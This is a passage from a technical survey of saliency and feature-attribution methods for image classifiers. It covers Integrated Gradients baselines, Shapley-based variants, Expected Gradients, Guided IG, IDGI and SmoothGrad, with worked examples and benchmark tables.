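|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient, Guided Backpropagation | Same | Same |
| Gradient × input | Changes | Changes |
| IG from a zero vector | Changes | Changes |
| IG from a black image | Same | Changes |
| LRP | Changes | Changes |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same |

PatternAttribution, a relative of LRP, takes each neuron's reference point from the covariance of the training data, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every input. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat. If the gradient at some digit x is g and the desired map is s, then the shift m_i = s_i/g_i − x_i makes gradient × input equal s wherever g_i isn't zero. Someone could use such a shift to make a map show almost anything without changing any predictions.

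SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input, did not help. Its maps changed exactly when its base method's maps did. In the two-pixel example, the noise averages out and leaves (2, 0) for network 1 and (0, −1) for network 2, as before.

IG, though, avoids this failure completely if the baseline is shifted by the same amount as the input. Then (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, so the map is the same for any m, including a checkerboard. This is a special case of the affine scale invariance that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn used to single out IG. The test therefore seems to reveal a problem less with IG itself than with defining a baseline by its numbers ("all zeros") or by a rule ("the smallest value") without checking what picture the numbers represent. This mistake is easy to make because in networks that subtract the training average, an array of zeros represents the average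 colour, not black.

### The Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley value

Methods that average over baselines often have "SHAP" in their names, after the Shapley value, which divides the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Let v(S) be what a group of players S can earn, and let N be the set of all n players. The share of player i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

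The last factor is what player i adds by joining S. The fraction is the proportion of the n! orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φ_i is the average amount that i adds over all orders.

Applying the Shapley value to a model requires defining the model's output when only a subset S of the features is present. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, give the features in S their input values and the others their baseline values. Their method, Baseline Shapley, generalises the Shapley–Shubik rule for sharing costs, while IG generalises the Aumann–Shapley rule.

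IG and Baseline Shapley disagree on f = x₁x₂² with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). On the straight line between them, both features equal α, so the partial derivatives are α² and 2α². Their averages, ⅓ and ⅔, are the IG scores. Baseline Shapley gives each feature ½, as Shapley–Shubik did for min(x₁, x₂), because the output rises only when both features have changed from 0 to 1. It evaluates f only at the corners of the square, where the exponent on x₂ makes no difference.

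Sundararajan and Najmi connect IG and Baseline Shapley by cutting each feature's change into m equal parts and treating every part as a separate player. With m = 1, this is Baseline Shapley. With m = 2, there are four players and x₁ gets 5/12, and as m grows its share approaches the ⅓ that IG gives. The choice between the two methods depends largely on whether intermediate values mean anything, as they do for a pixel's brightness but not for whether a patient smokes. Besides the axioms that the methods share, *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists proportionality for IG and demand monotonicity for Baseline Shapley. Demand monotonicity means that raising a feature that can only increase the output never lowers that feature's score.

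With a black baseline, Baseline Shapley gives black pixels a score of zero, as IG does, because switching a black pixel from its baseline value to its input value leaves the image unchanged.

### Expected Gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the single baseline with a distribution D, normally the training data. Expected Gradients (EG) is the average of the IG scores over baselines drawn from D:

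EG_i(x) = ∫ IG_i(x, x′) p_D(x′) dx′

where p_D(x′) is the probability density of the baseline x′. Written out, this is a double integral, over baselines and over positions α on the line. But an integral over α from 0 to 1 is the mean for a uniformly random α, and an integral weighted by p_D is the mean for a random baseline. The two combine into one expectation:

EG_i(x) = E[ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i ], with x′ drawn from D and α from 0 to 1

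One can estimate it by drawing k pairs of a training image and a value of α, computing the expression in brackets for each pair, and taking the mean. This takes k gradients, whereas running full IG for 100 baselines at 50 steps each would take 5,000.

For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), let D consist of the baselines 0 and 2 with equal weight. At x = 2, IG gives 1 from baseline 0 and 0 from baseline 2, so EG gives ½. This score equals the output at the input, 1, minus the mean output at the baselines, ½. In general, IG scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) for each baseline x′, so EG scores sum to f(x) minus the mean of f(x′) over D. EG also keeps the linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance of IG.

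Random sampling makes the estimate noisy. In this example, a single draw gives 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so the mean of 100 draws has a standard error of about 0.09, which is large for a true value of ½. By contrast, four evenly spaced steps gave the exact IG score from baseline 0. Sturmfels and colleagues also found that, in image networks, EG needed more samples than IG before its scores added up correctly.

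Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, where they penalised networks for attributions that, for example, varied too much between neighbouring pixels. They cite earlier work in which training with IG took up to 30 times longer than usual. With EG, a single draw per image at each training step was enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

As an explanation method, EG beat IG on 17 of 18 benchmark measures on synthetic data with correlated features. The margins were mostly around 2 percent, while the vanilla gradient was close to the random method on most measures. Erion and colleagues report p = 0.00007 from a binomial test, but that test treats the 18 measures as independent even though they all use the same synthetic data. The result supports a small advantage for EG in this setting, but the advantage may not carry over from table-like data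 to photographs.

### GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP

Some software libraries call the sampling estimate of Expected Gradients GradientSHAP. The version in Captum, a library for the PyTorch framework, can also add random noise to the input before each draw. Despite its name, GradientSHAP averages Aumann–Shapley scores, not Shapley values. For x₁x₂² with the single baseline (0, 0), its scores approach ⅓ and ⅔ as the number of samples grows, whereas the Shapley values are ½ each.

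DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores instead. DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. This takes only one backward pass, with no steps along the line from baseline to input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) describes each score as the effect of setting that feature to its reference value, with the scores summing to the difference in output. On the saturating function, from baseline 0 to input 2, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives a score of 1. From baseline 2 the score is 0, so DeepSHAP's average over the two baselines is also ½.

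Averaging the baselines first and computing a single map would take less computation. One earlier method did this, but *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that it is the wrong order for obtaining Shapley values. In the example, the mean of the baselines 0 and 2 is 1, where the function has already reached its maximum, so the score is 0 instead of ½.

DeepSHAP only approximates the Shapley value averaged over baselines. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes its estimates as biased, because DeepLIFT approximates each layer separately and joins the layers with a chain rule. Even a single ReLU can produce an error. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, but DeepLIFT gives about 1.33 and 0.67. Averaging over more baselines would not remove this bias, because the estimate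 for each baseline is already biased.

Any attribution method that needs a baseline can be averaged over baselines, so that no single baseline dominates the map. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) calls this expected attribution and applies it to IG, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value.

### What the averaging moves into the reference distribution

Averaging over baselines fixes the simplest failure, in which a pixel that matches the baseline gets no credit. For the edge detector, averaging equally over black and white baselines gives each pixel ½, so the black pixel gets credit. In a real image, a black pixel will differ from the same pixel in at least some of the training images, and each of those can contribute to its score when used as a baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues also trained a network on images of digits whose top-left corner they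 had altered so that its brightness revealed the class. The network depended on that corner, and EG maps, with training images as baselines, highlighted it.

However, averaging over baselines only partly solves the problem of pixels scoring zero because they match the baseline. In a linear model, the EG score of feature i is w_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the mean of that feature over the baselines. This equals the IG score with the mean image as the baseline, so any pixel that matches the mean scores zero. If the baselines are uniform noise, mid-grey pixels score zero instead of black ones. Averaging over baselines can give different scores from using the mean baseline only if the model is nonlinear.

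A Gaussian distribution centred on the input, which *A General Taylor Framework* describes as a common choice, is an extreme case. Its mean is the input itself, so in a linear model every score averages to zero. In a real network, any nonzero average comes from the curvature of the function and from clipping the noise to valid pixel values, which moves the mean for very dark or very bright pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this version of EG closely resembles SmoothGrad applied to gradient × input. However, SmoothGrad keeps the linear part because it multiplies each gradient by the noisy image, while EG multiplies it by the noise alone.

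The scores also depend on how common a feature is in the reference data. Suppose nine in ten of the baselines for the saturating function are 2 and one in ten is 0. The score at x = 2 falls from ½ to 0.1, although neither the model nor the input has changed. The new score is correct relative to these baselines, because most of them already produce the full output. But it is misleading as a measure of how much the model uses the feature. A feature that appears in nearly every training image could score close to zero even if the prediction would fail without it.

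Using real images as baselines does not keep the calculation on realistic images either. Sarpong and Commey point out that a line from a black image starts outside the training data, where nothing in training constrained the gradients. A line between two photographs starts and ends at realistic images, but its midpoint is a blend of the two. Sturmfels and colleagues criticize both IG and EG on this point, and they ask whether choosing a distribution of baselines only postpones the problem of choosing a baseline. Judging by the algebra, it seems to, at least for linear models.

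### Weighting the baselines, or building one for each input

Zhuo and Ge find the maps from Expected Gradients noisy, because a randomly drawn image of another class has little to do with the input and many of the differences between the two are irrelevant. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, object to weighting all baselines equally, since a few unsuitable ones can distort the average.

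Tran and colleagues compute an IG map from each of 5 to 10 baselines and count how many of the top-ranked pixels they must mask to halve the model's output. Baselines that require fewer pixels get more weight in the average. On six image networks, this weighted average improved on EG by 24 to 35 percent in a deletion test, and by 10 to 17 percent in overlap with the outlines of objects. The deletion result is not very convincing, because they use the masking of top-ranked pixels both to choose the weights and to measure success. The masking also requires a "neutral" fill value, which is itself a single baseline. The overlap result avoids this circularity, but it measures agreement with people's outlines, and a network may depend on something else. The effect of dropping poor baselines is also unclear. Tran and colleagues report that removing the worst three cut ResNet50's deletion score from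 0.029 to 0.014, but their table for the filtered method shows almost no change.

Their proof that weighting reduces variance assumes that each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of that baseline's scores, which the masking rule does not guarantee. Choosing the weights also means choosing a reference distribution, so the scores now sum to f(x) minus a weighted mean of the baseline outputs. On the saturating function, with weight w on baseline 0 and the rest on baseline 2, the score at x = 2 is w, which can be any value from 0 to 1.

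Shapley Integrated Gradients, from *A New Baseline Assumption of Integrated Gradients Based on Shapley Value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), chooses its baselines differently. According to *FRInGe* (2026), which reviews this line of work, the method samples baselines in proportions meant to imitate the groups of players in the Shapley formula.

Other proposals construct a separate baseline for each input. Zhuo and Ge pick an image of another class and change the input step by step until its representation in the network's second-to-last layer is close to that of the other image. The final image is the baseline, and the steps form the path. The baseline then differs from the input mainly in features the network uses, and on the Doberman the scores do cover the dog's body. But the result still depends on which other image one picks.

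Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that an input is neutral when the network scores the classes equally, so the baseline must lie on the decision boundary. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and selects one for each input. They also want the sign of a score to show whether raising a feature moves the input towards the class, which matters for features such as the volume of a brain region. Their experiments use synthetic data and do not test an obvious risk with photographs. The decision boundary of an image network is often so close to an input that an image on it looks identical to the original, and x − x′ would then be a pattern that nobody could interpret.

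Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, take the opposite view and fix the baseline from the input alone. They point out that a neutral input rarely produces a neutral output. DETR, a network that finds objects in images, still returns boxes and class scores for a completely black picture. They consider it close to impossible to work backwards from a desired output to an input, so they use the all-zero image and treat the network's output for it as the baseline output. They defend this choice by arguing that zero is the implicit reference point when anyone describes the content of an image. This is plausible for brightness, where zero means no light, but the black parts of the killer whale still score zero.

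## Noise within a single map

People call a saliency map noisy for two reasons. The first is visual noise, a scatter of high and low scores that looks meaningless to a person, such as bright specks in the sky behind a gazelle. The second is gradient fluctuation, a property of the network itself. The network's derivatives can change greatly even when the input changes too little to matter to the output.

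A function of one variable shows gradient fluctuation on its own:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x) stays within 0.01 of x, so its graph looks like a straight line with a slope of 1. But its derivative is 1 + 5 cos(500x), which ranges from −4 to 6 and goes from one extreme to the other when x changes by about 0.006. Where the slope is −4, the vanilla gradient implies that raising x lowers the output, but this is true only for increases of less than about 0.005.

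Visual noise in a map and fluctuation of the gradient between similar images can each occur without the other. Suppose a class score is f(m), where m is the average brightness of the n pixels in a ball. Each of those pixels has the derivative f′(m)/n, so the map shows an evenly shaded disc, even if an imperceptible change in the light reverses the sign of f′(m). A linear model whose weights for neighbouring pixels are 3, −2, 5 and −4 has a speckled map, but its gradient is the same for every image.

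### Fluctuating derivatives in deep networks

Smilkov and colleagues looked for fluctuation in a real image classifier by moving gradually from a photograph to a copy with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, which people can't distinguish from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel changed sharply. They plotted these derivatives as fractions of the largest entry in the gradient, to check that the swings were large compared with the rest of the map. The measurement covers only one pixel and one random direction, and the fractions can also change because the largest entry changes. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that these swings cause the specks in a map.

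Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* how depth can produce such swings. They built ReLU networks with random weights that map one number to another, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative is the sum of the weights of the ReLUs that are on. As the input rises, the ReLUs switch on one at a time and each adds its random weight, so the derivative follows a random walk, or brown noise, and has similar values at neighbouring inputs. With 24 layers, the derivative looks like white noise, in which the value at one input doesn't help predict the value at the next.

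The difference comes from the paths that backpropagation adds up. A path contributes to the gradient only if every ReLU along it is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the ReLUs in a layer and that a quarter of the ReLUs are on for both of any two inputs. Half of the ReLUs that are on for one input are therefore also on for the other. Of the paths active for the first input, half remain active for the second after one layer, a quarter after two and 1/2^L after L. Random weights make the contributions of different paths uncorrelated, so only the shared paths make the two gradients alike. The correlation between the gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

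Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal gets through regardless of which ReLUs are on. In a simple network of this kind, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 2 (1 from the skip connection and 1 from the layer) and the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by 1.5 (1 from the skip connection and ½ from the layer). The correlation after L layers is therefore (3/4)^L, or about 0.06 for ten layers. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's inputs to mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of data, slows the decay to roughly 1/√L. Also shrinking each layer's contribution to a tenth raises the theoretical correlation for 100 layers from 0.1 to 0.7.

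These results describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The results also describe how the same derivative varies across inputs, not how gradients vary between neighbouring pixels in one map. They make gradient fluctuation plausible, especially in deep networks without skip connections, but they don't explain why a trained network's map has specks.

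### Specks from the architecture

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) points out that many attribution methods rested on the claim that discontinuous or saturated gradients cause visual noise, although nobody had rigorously verified it. The paper proposes instead that the noise arises because irrelevant features often give a ReLU a positive input, which lets them pass through to later layers and lets the gradient flow back to them.

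*Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces the fine-grained part of the gradient mainly to max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Suppose a patch contains 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and a gradient of 1 arrives from above. Max-pooling sends all of it back to the cell containing 0.6 and nothing to the others, whereas average-pooling would send ¼ to each. Several max-pooling layers can break a smooth gradient into isolated points. In the paper's experiments, the gradient had more power at high spatial frequencies with max-pooling than with average-pooling.

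These specks are visual noise, but they need not fluctuate as the input changes, because the second cell receives the whole gradient until another cell has a larger value. They are also correct derivatives, since a slight change to any of the other three cells leaves the patch's output at 0.6.

### Why Integrated Gradients is still noisy

IG averages the gradient over a whole line, and for the ripple function from 0 to 1 this gives a slope of 0.995. But averaging along a line can only remove what varies along it. Consider

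F = x₁ + 5(x₂ − x₃)

with the baseline (0, 0, 0) and the input (1, 1, 1). Since x₂ equals x₃ all the way along the line, the output rises from 0 to 1 as if the second term were absent. The IG scores are 1, 5 and −5. They sum to 1, as completeness requires, but the two largest cancel. In a photograph, thousands of scores that cancel like this would look like specks.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* reports this imbalance in real networks. At points along the line, the full gradient was an order of magnitude larger than its component in the direction of travel. The rest of the gradient would tend to average out if it pointed in a random direction at each step, but it accumulates because gradients at different points on the line are correlated.

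Much of this noise comes from flat stretches of the line, where the class score barely changes. Miglani and colleagues found that attribution scores from the saturated part of the line outweigh those from the earlier part when the line is split where the class score has completed 90 percent of its rise. They also tried splitting it at 99 percent. The later scores then accounted for only 1 percent of the change in output, but their absolute values still added up to 1.6 times those of the earlier scores in Inception-v3, 1.07 times in ResNet-50 and 0.80 times in VGG-19. The flat stretch can contribute this much despite its smaller gradients because it can be longer than the stretch where the score climbs.

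With the split at 90 percent, the maps from the saturated part looked noisier and changed more when Miglani and colleagues perturbed the image slightly. For Inception-v3, the largest change over ten random perturbations averaged 67 percent of the map's size for the saturated part and 53 percent for the earlier part. Visual noise and gradient fluctuation therefore occurred in the same part of the line, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other.

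### Guided IG

Guided IG takes a different path to avoid the unwanted terms. A pixel gets credit only while its value is changing, and the credit is its derivative times the change. At each step, Guided IG computes the gradient and, of the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, moves only the tenth with the smallest absolute derivatives. The others stay where they are because their derivatives may be smaller later. This can help only where the function is nonlinear. F's derivatives are the same everywhere, so every path gives 1, 5 and −5.

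The path may stray into images unlike any in the training data. Guided IG can limit this by making the path pass through anchors, which are points on the straight line.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* includes a test on closed paths that run from an image through two random points and back. Each pixel's score should be zero, since every closed path has a reverse path that cancels it. On three networks, Guided IG's mean squared error was about a fifth to a quarter of IG's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guided IG favors paths with small derivatives, and a method that produces smaller scores will tend to have a smaller squared error whether or not the scores are right.

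Two other tests compare the maps with something outside the method. One measures how well high scores coincide with regions that people marked, and a result of 0.5 is chance level. The other, the softmax information curve (SIC), starts with a blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels. It measures how quickly the predicted probability recovers as the information in the image grows.

| Test | IG | Guided IG, no anchors | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
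|---|---|---|---|
| Marked regions, ImageNet (Inception) | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| Marked regions, Open Images (ResNet) | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Marked regions, retina photographs | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |
| SIC, ImageNet (Inception) | 0.499 | 0.516 | 0.546 |
| SIC, Open Images (ResNet) | 0.694 | 0.634 | 0.701 |

With 20 anchors, Guided IG beat IG in every row. Without anchors, it scored well below IG on the retina photographs, where the model detects eye disease, and also below IG on SIC for Open Images. For comparison, an edge detector that doesn't use the network scored 0.610 for marked regions on the ImageNet test, not far below IG's 0.655.

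*IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) later compared Guided IG with plain IG on 11 networks and found that the better method depended on how the test measured information. Guided IG had a lower SIC score on 10 of the 11 networks when information was measured by the size of the compressed image, but a higher score on all 11 when it was measured by structural similarity to the original. The paper does not mention using anchors with Guided IG.

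### IDGI

Yang and colleagues keep the path and change how each step assigns credit. Suppose a small step changes the output by d, and the gradient at its start is g. They split the step into a part along g, the direction in which the output rises fastest, and a part along which the output stays constant. They call the second part the noise direction and discard it. Their method, Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), then gives feature i the score

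d × g_i² / Σ_k g_k²

at each step and adds up the steps. The fractions sum to 1, so the scores still satisfy completeness.

For F, the squared derivatives are 1, 25 and 25, and IDGI gives scores of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. The large scores no longer cancel, but x₁, which by itself would account for the whole rise, now gets 2 percent of the credit. A feature can also get credit without changing. For x₁ + 3x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), only x₁ changes, and IG gives it the full output of 1. IDGI gives 0.1 to x₁ and 0.9 to x₂. Its scores seem closer to a measure of sensitivity, rescaled to have the right total, than to an attribution. This is an advantage in photographs, where black pixels can score above zero with a black baseline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI violates linearity, but consider this unimportant because people usually explain one nonlinear network, not a weighted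 sum of several.

In the IDGI paper's experiments, adding IDGI improved every method tested, on all 11 networks and every measure. For IG on Inception-v3, the SIC score rose from 0.087 to 0.294. The insertion score, which measures how fast the prediction recovers as top-ranked pixels are restored to a black image, rose from 0.348 to 0.478.

In *Strengthening Interpretability*, Singhi and Kumari (2024) repeated most of these tests on ten of the networks and confirmed most of the improvements. However, IDGI lowered the SIC score of IG on ResNet152V2 from 0.260 to 0.240. BlurIG, which integrates over progressively blurred copies of the image, also had slightly lower insertion and SIC scores with IDGI on MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2. When they measured information by structural similarity, these exceptions disappeared, apart from one tie. All four networks have skip connections, but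 Singhi and Kumari couldn't say why that would matter.

They also found that IDGI needs more steps than IG, because its formula treats the function as linear over each step, which is a poor approximation when the steps are long. On Inception-v3, cutting the number of steps from 128 to 8 lowered the insertion score of IG with IDGI by 0.224, from 0.419 to 0.195, but lowered plain IG's score by only 0.024. Guided IG's maps looked starkly different on a GPU and a CPU, probably because tiny rounding differences change which pixels it moves first, and each choice affects the later ones.

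The gains show that IDGI often ranks pixels in an order that restores the prediction sooner, but the part it discards may still be meaningful. In F, for example, the scores of 5 and −5 look like noise but correctly describe a model that adds five times x₂ and subtracts five times x₃.

### Whether the specks are true

Smilkov and colleagues raised the possibility that noisy maps are faithful because the network relies on pixels scattered across the image. If so, removing the specks hides what the network is doing. Results on the retina photographs give some reason to take this seriously. Applying SmoothGrad to IG lowered its agreement with the marked regions from 0.833 to 0.637, almost as far as Guided IG without anchors did. *Guided Integrated Gradients* suggests that sparser maps may suit these photographs better.

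One way to investigate the noise is to keep the map method fixed and change the network. Adversarial training alters each training image, within a small limit per pixel, in the way that most increases the network's error, and then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) compares the gradients of the training error for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The ordinary networks' gradients look very noisy, while those of the adversarially trained networks follow edges and other features that people recognise.

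Other kinds of training have a similar effect. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found the effect with randomized smoothing, another way to make a classifier robust. They changed an image's pixels to maximise the score of a chosen class. With an ordinary network this generally produces a grainy version of the original image, but with a robust one the result resembles that class. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images also made the maps cleaner.

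These results show that the vanilla gradient doesn't produce specks for every network, so much of the visual noise must come from the function that ordinary training produces. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that the adversarial examples that fool ordinary networks look like noisy copies of the original image. Small, scattered changes can therefore alter a prediction, so the specks are probably an accurate measure of sensitivity.

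It is less clear that the original prediction depends on those pixels. An ordinary network might use scattered patterns as evidence, or its derivatives might just ripple, as in f. Adversarial training would suppress both, since an attack can exploit steep ripples in thousands of pixels at once, so cleaner maps after such training are consistent with either explanation. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* also cautions that claims about robust networks' alignment with human perception rest mostly on visualizations, and *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) says the mechanism is still unclear.

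### Training for cleaner maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured these effects in ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an added smoothing block. The smoothing block comes after the network's first block of layers. It blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. For sparsity, they used the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total. They also ran a removal test, in which a higher score means accuracy falls faster as the top-ranked pixels are removed.

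| Vanilla gradient | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Network accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Gini index, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gini index, ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Removal test, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Removal test, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but hardly any sparser on ImageNette, a set of ten easy classes from ImageNet. This is perhaps because each pixel could be altered by only 1/255 on ImageNette, compared with 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Even with this low limit, accuracy on ImageNette fell by 25 points. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) had found that networks trained with a low limit have aligned gradients and are about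 as accurate as ordinary networks, so the large loss may come from the training settings.

The smoothed networks' maps score slightly better in the removal tests, but each map is tested on its own network, and some networks may lose accuracy faster when pixels are removed. The same problem affects any comparison of maps across training methods. A clean map of a robust network explains only that network, so it can't be treated as a corrected map of the ordinary one.

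Bhusal and colleagues use curvature to explain why smoothing helps. For a one-layer model H(w·x), they prove that the gradient changes by at most the product of H's largest curvature, the squared length of w, and the size of the change in the input. This bound has no bearing on visual noise, because the gradient of such a model is always a multiple of w. Lower curvature steadies the map's strength and sign but leaves its pattern of specks unchanged. Any effect on the specks must come from training that changes the weights, or from interactions between layers, which the one-layer model leaves out.

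They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate vanilla gradient maps from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, without telling them which network each map came from. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with smoothing. The ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. The students trusted the ordinary networks least, even though those networks were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the others on both datasets.

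## Averaging over noisy copies of the input or the weights

SmoothGrad tries to remove the noise from a map without retraining the network. It adds random noise to the input many times, makes a saliency map of each noisy copy and takes the mean of the maps. Smilkov and colleagues reasoned that if a derivative swings between images that look identical, its average over many such images should mean more than its value at any one of them. For a base method M, an input x and n copies,

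SG(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M(x + ε_k)

where each ε_k is an array of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The base method is usually the vanilla gradient, but it can be any other. The steps are:

1. Choose the noise level σ and the number of copies n.
2. Make n copies of the input and add fresh noise to every value in each copy.
3. Compute the base map of each copy, always for the same class.
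4. Average the n maps pixel by pixel.

Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a fraction of the input's range (maximum minus minimum). They recommend 10 to 20 percent, which for pixel values from 0 to 255 means a standard deviation of about 25 to 51. They thought this range balanced a sharp map against the structure of the original image, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little change in the maps when n exceeded 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) still uses settings in line with these, applying SmoothGrad with 10 percent noise and 50 copies to maps of the training images that influenced a prediction.

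The evidence for SmoothGrad in 2017 was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged its maps more coherent than those of the vanilla gradient and IG, meaning that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background, and they could not explain why. Averaging also made IG and Guided Backpropagation maps look more coherent, and it worked best on networks trained on noisy images. Smilkov and colleagues chose both of SmoothGrad's settings by inspection too, and they did not attempt a numerical comparison because they had no ground truth. Inspection can establish that a map looks clean, but not that the network uses the highlighted pixels.

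### The gradient of a blurred model

SmoothGrad's average has an exact meaning. Let F be the class score, and define a blurred model whose output at x is the mean of F over noisy copies of x:

F_σ(x) = E[F(x + ε)] = ∫ F(x + ε) p(ε) dε

where p is the Gaussian density of the noise. This is the operation that photo software calls Gaussian blur, except that it blurs the network's output over the space of possible images and leaves the image itself alone. Since the noise doesn't depend on x, the derivative can move inside the average:

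∂F_σ/∂x_i = E[∂F/∂x_i (x + ε)]

SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as n grows. SmoothGrad with the vanilla gradient therefore estimates the vanilla gradient of F_σ, as Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. The kinks of a ReLU network don't affect this result, because a noisy copy of the input almost never lands exactly on a border between two linear regions.

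In the toy network with two ReLUs, the point (3, 1) lies on such a border, with a gradient of (2, 2) on one side and (1, 5) on the other. With a little noise, half of the copies of (3, 1) fall on each side, so SmoothGrad averages the two gradients and gives (1.5, 3.5). As the input moves across the border, the proportions shift gradually, so the average changes gradually instead of jumping.

A SmoothGrad map therefore explains the blurred model, and it describes the original network only to the extent that the two behave alike near the input. It also still measures sensitivity, so it can be close to 0 where the function saturates. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises below x = 1 and is flat above it. At x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never reaches the rising part, so SmoothGrad is practically 0, like the vanilla gradient. With a standard deviation of 1, about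 16 percent of the copies reach it, and SmoothGrad is about 0.16. This is the slope of the blurred function at x = 2, where the original function is flat.

With the recommended settings, the blur is substantial. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, a noisy copy of a 224 × 224 colour image lies at a distance of about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39 from the original, a fifth of the distance from a black image to a mid-grey one. The distance hardly varies between copies: nearly all lie between 38.6 and 39.0 away, and none are close to the original.

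Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiseGrad* that noise of 10 to 20 percent often pushes images across the decision boundary and significantly lowers the network's accuracy. They suspect that this is partly why SmoothGrad works, because some of the noisy copies land where the class score is steepest and contribute large gradients. This is a hypothesis, but it could fill a gap in the original explanation, which is that SmoothGrad averages out rapid swings in the derivatives. Smilkov and colleagues saw these swings under noise of only 0.01, so if they were the whole problem, much weaker noise should have been enough. The forward passes already supply the noisy copies' class scores, so averaging them takes almost no extra computation and shows whether the blurred model still makes the prediction that the map is supposed to explain.

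The identity holds only for signed averages. Suppose a pixel's derivative is 3 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half. The signed average is 1, which is the slope of the blurred model. The average of the absolute values is 2, which is not the size of that slope. Taking the absolute value after averaging avoids the problem because it only discards the sign of a correct gradient. Both orders have been called SmoothGrad. Smilkov and colleagues' formula averages signed maps, whereas *BayesGrad* (Akita, Nakago and colleagues, 2018) presents SmoothGrad as an average of the gradients' lengths.

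### Blurring and sampling error

The ripple function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x), whose slope is 1 + 5 cos(500x), shows what each setting does. Averaging a cosine over Gaussian noise shrinks it by a known factor, so the blurred function has the slope

1 + 5 exp(−500²σ²/2) cos(500x)

With σ = 0.005, the exponential is 0.044, and the ripple in the slope shrinks from ±5 to about ±0.22. With σ = 0.01, the ripple shrinks to about ±0.00002, so the blurred slope is effectively 1.

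In practice, SmoothGrad estimates this expected value by averaging n random slopes, which have a standard deviation of about 3.5 (the square root of 12.5) at either noise level. With 50 copies, the mean has a standard error of 3.5/√50, or about 0.5. So at σ = 0.01, where blurring has removed the ripple entirely, a run will commonly return anything from 0.5 to 1.5. At σ = 0.005, the sampling error is more than twice the ripple that remains.

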